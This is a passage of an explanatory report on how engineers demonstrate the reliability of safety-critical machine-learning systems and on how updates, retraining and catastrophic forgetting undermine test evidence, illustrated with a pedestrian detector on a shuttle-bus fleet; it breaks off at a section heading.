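# Trade-offs between reliability and task performance in safety-critical learning systems

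## Reliability, task performance and systems that learn

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft autopilot, insulin pump, car brake or weapon, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Regulators mostly approve these systems as fixed products. A manufacturer tests one version, an authority accepts the evidence, and every unit sold afterwards must match the approved version. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a designer, and their makers improve them by collecting more data and changing them. This raises the questions of whether a system that keeps changing can meet a standard written for fixed products, and whether making a system more reliable makes it worse at its job.

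Answering either question usefully requires separate definitions of "reliable", "safe" and "good at its job", which mean roughly the same thing in ordinary speech.

### The terms, and a detector that fails in fog

A camera system that detects pedestrians for a shuttle bus might classify every image correctly in clear weather and every image wrongly in fog. If 1% of its images are foggy, its task performance, meaning how well it does its job on average over ordinary cases, is 99%. Another detector might also score 99% but make its errors at random, in any weather.

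Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Suppose the requirement is 100 images in a row without an error. The fog-blind detector always meets it in clear weather and never in fog. The rival, if its errors are independent of one another, meets it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, in any weather. A buyer who knows only the 99% accuracy figure cannot calculate any of these probabilities. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy measures capability, while a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions.

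That range of conditions is the system's operating domain, and which system is better can depend on where the owner sets its limits. If the bus company keeps its buses in the garage on foggy mornings, the fog-blind detector is the better purchase, because it never fails on the days the buses run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also hold that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its own operating domain.

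The definition of reliability used here is close to the one in ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary standard. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes that standard. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) uses a looser definition from another civil standard, which defines reliability in terms of consistent intended behaviour.

Robustness means keeping performance when inputs are disturbed, unusual or deliberately altered. The detector that fails in fog is not robust to fog. NIST also includes under robustness a requirement that a system keep potential harm to people low in an unexpected setting, which is closer to safety.

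Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and it depends on what surrounds the detector at least as much as on the detector. A bus that halts whenever visibility drops provides poor service but is fairly safe. If the detector's specification leaves out wheelchair users, a bus whose detector meets that specification perfectly is reliable but dangerous. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes the engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote in one of her books that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". IEEE, the engineers' professional body, gives the example of a machine that works exactly as intended but exposes its operators to toxins all day.

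Both Pan and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues put a number on risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity can give frequent minor harms and rare severe ones the same risk. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, a harm of 0.01 on every trip carries the same risk as a harm of 1 on every hundredth trip, though the first might be a jolt and the second a death. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

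Standards use "trustworthiness" as the umbrella term for all of this, together with security, transparency and related properties. It is a rather poor measure because these properties do not rise and fall together. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared more than 500 models on accuracy, two kinds of robustness, the quality of their confidence estimates and their ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, and found that improvements on these five measures were mostly independent of one another. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same warning in its title. Reports that reliability improved, or that improving it made something else worse, therefore need to specify which measure of reliability they used.

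### Training, parameters and updates

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters: thousands in a small neural network, billions or more in a large one. Training sets their values. A program runs the model on examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and nudges each parameter in the direction that shrinks the error, many times over. If θ stands for all the parameters together and L(θ) for the average error over the training examples, one step is

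θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, gives the slope of the error for each parameter and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. An update is any later change to θ, usually from more such steps on newer data.

L is an average, so it is closely related to task performance. If 1% of the training images contain fog, a model that gets all of them wrong and everything else right has an error rate of only 1%, which leaves ordinary training little to improve. Performance in fog therefore barely affects the average, even when a reliability requirement specifically covers it.

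The system also uses the same parameters θ for every input. A training step that corrects its answer on a foggy image therefore changes θ for clear images too, and may make some correct answers wrong. No one can edit only the system's behaviour in fog, the way a programmer might edit one line of a conventional program, and be sure that its other behaviour stays the same.

Developers can stop this process at release, restart it from time to time, or leave it running. Those are the three regimes of change.

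A frozen system finishes its training before release, and its parameters do not change in use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, calls this "learned AI". If a bus has a frozen detector that cannot detect objects in fog, that flaw will remain for as long as the bus runs.

Under versioned updating, the parameters also stay fixed in use, but the maker collects data from the field, trains a new version offline and releases it. The bus company's supplier might gather foggy images all winter and ship an improved detector in spring. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, each new version must go through safety assurance, the work of producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in it. That work limits how often the maker can release new versions.

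A continually learning system, which the FAA calls "learning AI", updates its parameters during use, based on the data it receives. If each bus adjusted its own detector after every foggy morning, the company would eventually have as many different detectors as buses. Nobody can qualify every version, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this kind of assurance as a research topic.

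An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, is a frozen system by the definition above if its parameters stay fixed, but its behaviour can still change when its stored memory, instructions or tools change. Pan and colleagues count all of these as configuration changes that call for retesting whatever they affect.

### Why engineers test a fixed version

A static standard is a requirement that an assessor checks once, on a fixed version of a system, and that is then assumed to hold until the next approved change. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) dates most formal approaches to safety engineering to the years after the Second World War. The US Atomic Energy Commission was then arguing in public about nuclear power, airlines faced passengers who doubted that flying was safe, chemical plants were growing along with concern about pollution, and the Department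 of Defense was building ballistic missiles. These fields developed quite different methods, but people in all of them wanted evidence before use because even a first accident would do too much harm to be an acceptable way of finding a fault.

Evidence from testing before deployment is useful afterwards only if the system in service is the same as the one tested. When a part does not change, its hours of testing add up, as do its hours of service across a whole fleet. These accumulated hours are needed because the permitted failure rates are so low. Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's aim of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which a short trial of any one version could hardly verify.

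Conventional engineering relies on explanation as well as testing. A designer starts from what the aircraft must do, derives what each system and then each component must do, and can show how each requirement serves the one above it. In the FAA's account, machine learning breaks those links. The lowest-level description of a trained network is its weights (parameters that multiply the signals passing through it), and nobody can trace a given weight back to a requirement. A learned component therefore depends more on test evidence than a designed one does, and changing its parameters puts that evidence in doubt.

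Static standards have always allowed for some change. Parts wear, mechanics replace them, and aviation authorities monitor products in service. But the approach assumes that changes are few, deliberate and visible to the assessor. It also assumes that the surroundings stay within the range considered at approval, which freezing the product does not ensure. Drift is a change over time in the data a system meets, or in the system itself, that makes earlier test results less valid. For example, a pedestrian detector trained before electric scooters became common can become less reliable even if its parameters don't change. The main argument for letting systems learn after release is that a frozen system, though still the one that was tested, may no longer suit the conditions it operates in.

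### The trade-off frontier

Suppose the bus company's supplier can build only four versions of the detector. Reliability here is the chance that a detector goes a month in service without missing a pedestrian.

| Version | Task performance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% |
| B | 98% | 96% |
| C | 96% | 98% |
| D | 97% | 92% |

A version is on the trade-off frontier if no other achievable version does at least as well on both measures and better on one. A, B and C are all on it. Moving from A to B lowers task performance by one point and cuts the bad months from 10 in 100 to 4. Moving from B to C lowers task performance by two points and cuts the bad months only from 4 to 2, so each bad month avoided means giving up six times as much performance as before. Choosing among the three requires judging how bad a missed pedestrian is compared with, say, a needless stop, which the table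 doesn't show.

D lies below the frontier. An owner who replaces D with B gains one point of task performance and four points of reliability. There is a trade-off between the two along the frontier in this example, but D doesn't have to give anything up to become more reliable.

In practice, nobody has the complete table. Researchers know only the best versions built so far, and a new method can add a row. A version E with 99% task performance and 97% reliability would remove A and B from the frontier, leaving C as the choice only for those who need the last point of reliability. If an experiment finds that one way of making a model more robust lowers its accuracy by five points, that result applies only to the method tested, and a better method may lower accuracy less. If a change improves both measures, the starting point was below the frontier as it now stands, but the next improvement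 may or may not require a trade-off.

Results from language-model agents fit this picture better than they fit a simple trade-off. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. The recent models were more accurate, broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately. But overall reliability rose only slightly over that period, and consistency between runs improved little. Performance and reliability can therefore improve together across generations of models, but improving one does not automatically improve the other.

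### Where a trade-off comes from

Even on the frontier, the reason for the exchange matters, since it decides what anyone can do about it.

Some trade-offs are built into the task. Suppose that 2% of the camera's images show an upright grey blur, that 19 in 20 of these blurs are posts and one is a pedestrian, and that nothing in the image tells them apart. A detector gets every other image right. If it labels all blurs as posts, it is correct on 99.9% of images, but its chance of getting through 20 blurs without missing a pedestrian is 0.95^20, about 36%. If it labels them all as pedestrians it never misses one, and its accuracy falls to 98.1%. More training data will not help, nor will a cleverer network, because the information is absent from the image. (A radar might supply it. "Built into the task" always means the task with these inputs.)

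Other trade-offs come from limited data or an immature method. Training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to follow users' instructions lowered its scores on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Jan Leike, who worked on the model, reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. He uses "tax" to mean the cost of making a model behave as its users and developers intend, and adds that such training sometimes raises test scores, making the tax negative. NIST notes that techniques for protecting privacy can also reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

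Making a system safer can also take extra money or time without making the finished system worse. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The whole process took about nine months at first and about three once the team could reuse its code and data. Developers can also partly make up for lost performance by spending more on computing. If a safer model matches the old one only by producing two answers each time and keeping the better one, Leike counts the extra computing as a 100% tax.

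For conflicts between values such as accuracy and fairness, the Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* similarly separates true dilemmas from "dilemmas in practice", which exist because of current technology, time and resources, and from false dilemmas, where another option was available. Its example of an exaggerated dilemma is a company that calls a sacrifice of privacy unavoidable without having studied the alternatives. The owner of version D who refuses to look at B is in a similar position. For safety-critical systems, it helps to divide the practical dilemmas further into those that need research because methods are lacking and those that need a budget for more testing time.

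Testing delays the release of better versions, which can look as if the safety rules made the detector worse. If each monthly version adds 0.2 points of task performance and approval takes six months, the detectors on the buses run 1.2 points behind the one in the laboratory. Faster assurance would remove that gap without moving any version along the frontier. A larger testing budget does not solve the problem in the same way for a detector that keeps learning on every bus, because the version on the road is no longer the one that passed the test.

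## How a fixed system is shown to be reliable, and what an update does to the evidence

The simplest way to show that a fixed system is reliable is to run it many times and see no failures. Suppose each trial fails with the same probability p and no trial affects another. The system then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, an assessor makes n large enough that a system as bad as that would pass at most one time in 20:

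(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure probability is below p takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) independent trials without a failure. When p is small, this is roughly 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For a failure probability of 0.001, the full formula gives 2,995 trials. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,740, and all the others must succeed.

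For the pedestrian detector on the shuttle bus, a trial might be one encounter with a pedestrian rather than one camera frame, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss her in the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that successive decisions by a car's software can depend on one another, so independence is "only approximate, at best". The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the bus will operate, so 2,995 encounters in sunshine are not evidence that the detector works in fog.

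### From trials to flight hours

Systems that run continuously need a failure rate per hour. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the conversion at NASA. If a system processes K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−λt), with λ = Kp

where λ is the number of failures per hour. The rule of three still works: 95% confidence that the rate is below λ takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. For civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, that means 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft that never lands.

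The target is more reasonable than the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure if the target were met. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, a much looser target for each would be hard to defend.

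Butler and Finelli worked with a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. These figures assume that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that if p varied with time, the tester would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which would require even more testing. They were considering variation during a mission, but a system that keeps learning in use has the same problem.

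Self-driving cars have an easier reliability target, but it is still hard to demonstrate by test driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A self-driving car would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, so the same test for injuries would need only a few million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

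A fleet of more than 100 cars would cover the 8.8 billion miles sooner. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take 14 years. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to a full release, so the evidence would come after the release decision it was meant to inform. The software would also have to stay the same for all 14 years.

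A second post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* raises a deeper objection. Nobody builds a car without precautions that give some confidence before it drives, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini had already worked out a version of the answer. For an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing, the probability of getting through the next t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

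R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. Prior confidence can raise those odds, but someone who wants even odds of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test must essentially have believed before the test that the system would run that long.

Engineers have mostly dealt with this by not requiring proof that software meets such numbers. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the avionics guidance of the time set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could confirm one, and relied on good development practice instead. Under British nuclear guidance, designers were never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure can confirm that figure. Separate protection must then make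 up the difference between that figure and the reliability the plant needs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, even though it also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### A fleet with weekly updates

Suppose the bus company runs 1,000 buses for 70 hours a week each and wants to show that they have fewer than one serious failure per ten million hours. It needs about 30 million hours without a serious failure. At 70,000 hours a week, that takes 428 weeks, or a little over eight years.

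If the supplier releases a new version every week and the count of hours goes back to zero each time, no version gets past 70,000 hours.

| How long a version stays in use | Clean hours it can collect | Failure rate this supports (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| One day, each bus learning separately | 10 | 1 in 3.3 hours |
| One week | 70,000 | 1 in 23,000 hours |
| 13 weeks | 910,000 | 1 in 304,000 hours |
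| One year | 3.64 million | 1 in 1.2 million hours |
| 428 weeks | 30 million | 1 in 10 million hours |

The company would need 428,000 buses to reach the target with weekly releases. The top row is worse, because buses that each learn for themselves no longer share a version, so their hours can't be added together.

If the count has to restart after each update, frequent updating leaves the company with too little evidence to show that any version meets the target, even if each version is twice as safe as the one before.

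### What can carry over from the old version

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view for self-driving cars. Road tests support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, and every new version needs some road testing of its own. For machine-learning components it judges that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what a change has left alone. (Why an update shifts behaviour that nobody meant to change is the subject of the next section.)

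The oldest alternative is the reliability growth model. Engineers find a fault, fix it, record how long the program runs before the next failure, and extrapolate the trend to the latest version. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for a small experimental program. Reaching their target would have required fixing 23 faults, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years.

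Reliability growth models also tend to assume that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad fix can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be a long run without failure after the fix. Testing would then have to start again even after a change to one line of code. The assumption that fixes work is harder to defend when a network is retrained, because retraining changes many parameters at once.

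A more careful approach is to quantify confidence that the update did no harm. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider an old system A and its replacement B, and let c be the assessor's confidence that B fails no more often than A. The assessor states only a few beliefs, since most assessors couldn't justify a full probability distribution over possible failure rates. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then finds the worst result that any distribution consistent with those beliefs could give.

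If the assessor knows that A fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% sure that B is no worse, the worst-case expected failure probability of B before any tests is

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.001) = 0.1009

because in the remaining 10% of cases B might fail every time. A little testing removes most of that fear. Take an assessor who is 99% sure, though not certain, that A's failure probability is at most 0.001. The worst case for B is 0.111 with no tests, 0.0051 after ten clean demands and 0.00104 after 1,000. But it never drops below 0.001, however long B runs, unless the assessor can say more about A, for example that it may contain no faults at all.

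The same work shows that using everything believed about A's failure rate as the starting belief about B is optimistic, even when B is certainly no worse than A. In one of the paper's examples, the worst-case expected failure probability after 10,000 demands without a failure is 0.000138, while reusing A's distribution gives about 0.000083. The gap arises because the improvement may have removed only the high failure rates, which testing would have exposed anyway, and left moderate ones that can go undetected through 10,000 demands.

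*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the usual all-or-nothing choice between keeping old evidence and discarding it. The paper applies conservative Bayesian inference to a numerical example of a self-driving car that has driven through winter and now faces summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises confidence in the safety claim from 0.844 to about 0.899. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, and further winter driving adds less and less.

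That is a ratio of roughly eight to one with the software unchanged. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The same formula could handle an update, but weather statistics would no longer justify the 90% figure, and it isn't obvious what would justify it for a retrained network.

Proven-in-use arguments rely more directly on service history, on the reasoning that a component that has worked for years elsewhere should work here. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation for the two highest safety levels of a million operating hours and at least two years' experience, with documentation of even minor changes. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure support a rate of one failure in about 334,000 hours, so the history can be only part of the case. The insistence on documenting even minor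 changes also rules out most of what a weekly retraining pipeline does.

### Unchanged parts and side-by-side comparison

An update rarely replaces the whole system. If the supplier retrains the detector but does not change a simple monitor that can stop the bus, earlier tests of the monitor might still count. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the related point that a subsystem that only has to bring a self-driving car to a safe stop may need no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods and use the result as prior evidence.

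The gain could be large enough to make weekly updates practical. One week without a dangerous detector error supports a rate of at most one such error in 23,000 hours. If the monitor misses at most one in 428 of those errors, the combined rate is at most one in ten million hours. Showing that the monitor is that good takes only about 1,280 trials without a miss. With 95% confidence in each figure, confidence in both together is at least 90%.

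The multiplication is valid only if those trials resemble the errors that the new detector makes. An update can change the errors, and the detector and monitor may both fail on the hardest scenes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli also show that a test can easily miss joint failures. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. So evidence about an unchanged part carries over, but the claim that it will catch the updated part's mistakes needs new evidence.

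Another option is to compare the two versions on the same inputs. A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the updated version gets wrong. Every failure of the new version is either one that the old version shared or a regression, so

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(regression)

To keep a claim of one failure in ten million hours roughly intact, the company has to show that regressions are about as rare, which again requires 30 million hours of driving, but this time the driving can be recorded. Computers can replay years of driving in a few days, and people need to examine only the cases where the two versions disagree.

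Replay suits a detector better than a whole vehicle, because a new version of the vehicle that brakes earlier will meet different situations from those in the recording. Salako and Muhammad describe this difficulty for a monitor that decides when to intervene. After the car has braked, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it with a model of the traffic. They also show that coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic reliability claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. If a log counts four failures, the assessor most needs to know how many were needless stops and how many were missed hazards, but a coarse log may not separate them.

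### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual form, which consists of claims about the system, facts offered as evidence, and arguments for why the facts support the claims. For the buses, the top claim might be that they are acceptably safe on a certain route in daylight. The claims below it would include one that the detector finds pedestrians often enough, with test results as evidence, and another that the brakes stop the bus in time.

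After an update, an engineer can use this structure to trace which claims rest on results from the old version. For example, the brake test results still hold after the detector is retrained. In classical engineering, the argument then stays much the same until the next design change. Lee and colleagues note that owners of some AI applications can't count on this stability, since another company may maintain the underlying model and change it without notice.

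Living, or dynamic, safety cases are meant to keep the safety argument current as the system changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the aim for automated vehicles as an argument that covers future releases as well as the existing system. So far, prototypes have automated parts of this process.

Part of handling an update is working out which safety claims it has invalidated. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting claims after each change into valid, invalid and uncertain, and estimating the cost of renewing the evidence behind each. The paper demonstrates only an earlier step, using a model of a robot that patrols a nuclear store. When results from one of two mathematical checking tools change, a plugin rewrites the corresponding part of the safety argument, but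 results from the other tool still have to be linked by hand. The robot's controller follows explicit rules, such as slowing down above one radiation level and halting above a higher one. The monitoring and updating phases exist only as a design, and the demonstration does not cover the harder case of a retrained network.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes how to automate the release decision. Each safety result is stored in a machine-readable record with a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact model it describes, so nobody can attach an old result to a new version unnoticed. Rules then derive claims about a combined system from claims about its parts, and a gate blocks any release that does not meet the thresholds. Zhao's prototype did this for a language model that looks up documents before answering.

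The gate's reliability depends on its rules. Zhao suggests, as a conservative rule, that two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a voting pair with a score of 0.6. But if the two fail on different inputs and a split vote counts as a failure, the pair succeeds on only 40% of inputs. Zhao's example policy also uses a threshold of 0.95, which is a long way from one failure in ten million hours. Automation makes it quicker to check a release against the evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing hours of evidence.

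Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, address what happens in operation. They use safety performance indicators, an idea from the UL 4600 standard for autonomous products: each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim, and crossing the threshold counts against that claim. Their test system detects traffic cones at roadworks in a driving simulator. Before release it had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. In operation, a frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and the method groups frames in tens. With r good frames and s violations in a group,

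belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method then merges these values with the existing confidence in the claim and applies an extra penalty for violations, so that confidence drops immediately after a run of bad frames and recovers slowly. The method behaved as intended in simulation.

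The output is a useful warning signal but not a failure probability, and Herd and colleagues deliberately depart from the standard Bayesian update. They also assume that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when a car drives past the same row of cones. A larger problem is that the simulator has the position of every cone, but on a real road a detector doesn't record the cones it misses.

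### Failures that monitoring finds too late

Monitoring finds a rare failure only after somebody has been hurt, and in the bus fleet it can also miss a bad update. Suppose one weekly update raises the rate of serious failures tenfold, from one in ten million hours to one in a million. At that rate, the fleet would have its first such failure after about 14 weeks on average. The chance of seeing none during the version's single week in service is 93%, so the next release would usually replace it before anyone learned that it was bad. If the flaw persisted through later versions, an accident would eventually reveal it, but would not show which update introduced it.

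UL 4600 partly addresses this by distinguishing lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as low-confidence classifications. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every serious failure. The old version would produce about seven near misses a week and the bad one about 70, so the company would notice within a day or two. This works if somebody can detect the near misses and if their relation to accidents stays the same after the update. Detecting them is possible but takes a lot of work. In a large American trial of connected vehicles that Salako and Muhammad describe, the cars recorded sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts used the recordings to separate valid, false and missed alerts. It is harder to ensure that the ratio stays stable, because a new version could have fewer near misses overall and still contain a fault that gives no warning.

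Releasing a version to a few vehicles first limits the damage from such a fault. Salako and Muhammad cite work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which each clean stage of a rollout justifies a somewhat larger next one. The stages have to be small for someone with little prior confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a version with 7,000 clean hours has a 91% chance of another 700 clean hours, but only a 9% chance of another 70,000, which is what the whole fleet drives in a week. A careful rollout would therefore take much longer than the week between releases. Buses that each learn on their own cannot have a small first stage, because every bus runs a version that no other bus has tried.

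## What continued learning does to a system's behaviour

A toy detector with two parameters is enough to show how an update that fixes one fault can cause another. It gives each image a score, adding w₁ if the image contains an upright shape and w₂ if it contains sharp edges, and it reports a pedestrian when the score is above one half. A lamp post in clear weather has both features, while a pedestrian in fog has only the upright shape. (A real detector would have many more features, including some that tell people from posts in clear weather.)

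Both weights start at zero, so the detector correctly ignores lamp posts but also misses pedestrians in fog. The supplier then trains it only on foggy pedestrians, with a target score of 1. Each training step raises w₁ but leaves w₂ unchanged, because the foggy images have no sharp edges. Once w₁ reaches 1, the detector finds every pedestrian in fog, but it also reports every lamp post in clear weather as a pedestrian, since posts now score 1 too.

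Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to −1 would have handled both cases. The detector had room for both behaviours and lost one because the new data contained no posts. For a network of any size, one small training step on new data changes the average error on old data by roughly

change in L_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

If the old and new data require similar changes to the parameters, the product of their gradients is positive, and learning the new data also reduces the error on the old data. If they require opposite changes, the error on the old data rises.

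Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge during training on new data. *CapTrack* (2026) cites work on it going back to 1989. Developers can limit it by making smaller updates to the network's parameters or holding some of them fixed, but the network then learns new things more slowly. Researchers call this the conflict between stability and plasticity. In an example from *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a small language model adapted to science questions learned faster when trained on example answers than when trained by reward, but it also forgot more.

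### Better on average, worse on 300 cases

Suppose the supplier tests two versions of the detector on the same 10,000 images. The old version gets 9,000 right and the new one gets 9,200 right, but the new version gets 300 images wrong that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
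| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as 100(G − L)/N, where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of test cases. Here the change is 100 × (500 − 300)/10,000, or 2 points. The same change could come from 200 gains and no losses, or from 1,000 gains and 800 losses, so a reader can infer very little about the number of regressions from the two accuracy figures. The 300 regressions are 3% of the test cases but more than a third of the new version's errors, and the bus company cannot anticipate them from its experience with the old version.

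Regressions can occur even when the data has not changed. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would cause regressions on about 5.2%. Replacing AlexNet, an early deep network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused regressions on 3%. Many parameter settings give about the same average error but make errors on different images, and ordinary training does not favour the setting closest to the old version. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes the same effect for robustness, where the new version can fail on altered inputs that the old one handled correctly.

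Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) later found mostly low to moderate forgetting in language models, less than earlier research had suggested. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, they counted lost and gained answers question by question for almost 30 combinations of model and further training, and corrected for guessing. Without that correction, two models picking at random among four options would seem to show forgetting on about 19% of questions (0.25 × 0.75). Losses were larger on questions about culture, while mathematics often improved a good deal, so an overall average would partly hide both. The two kinds of training that differed in the small science model caused similar amounts of forgetting here.

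Multiple-choice tests can miss other losses. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for programming might answer a question about the US president and then add some code. *CapTrack* also notes that most studies test only a small fraction of what a model can lose.

The bus fleet's safety target allows about one regression in ten million hours, so even a low rate of forgetting is too high. Yan and colleagues measured several regressions per hundred images.

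### People who know the old version

Regressions do extra damage when a person supervises the system, because that person has learned when to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a game with paid online workers. An AI called Marvin suggested whether an object was defective and was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct suggestion earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and rejecting a suggestion and computing the answer instead earned nothing. Accepting every suggestion earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

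Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better if Marvin now made mistakes only on some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. If the update introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than players who kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

The players could not check Marvin's answer by looking, whereas a doctor or a bus driver can sometimes check a system's output that way, so the effect may be weaker at work. But the same mechanism applies there too. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has spent a year learning that a 95% accurate system is trustworthy for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes its errors on elderly patients. A supervisor whose system changes every week may never finish learning where the current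 version fails.

### Networks that stop learning

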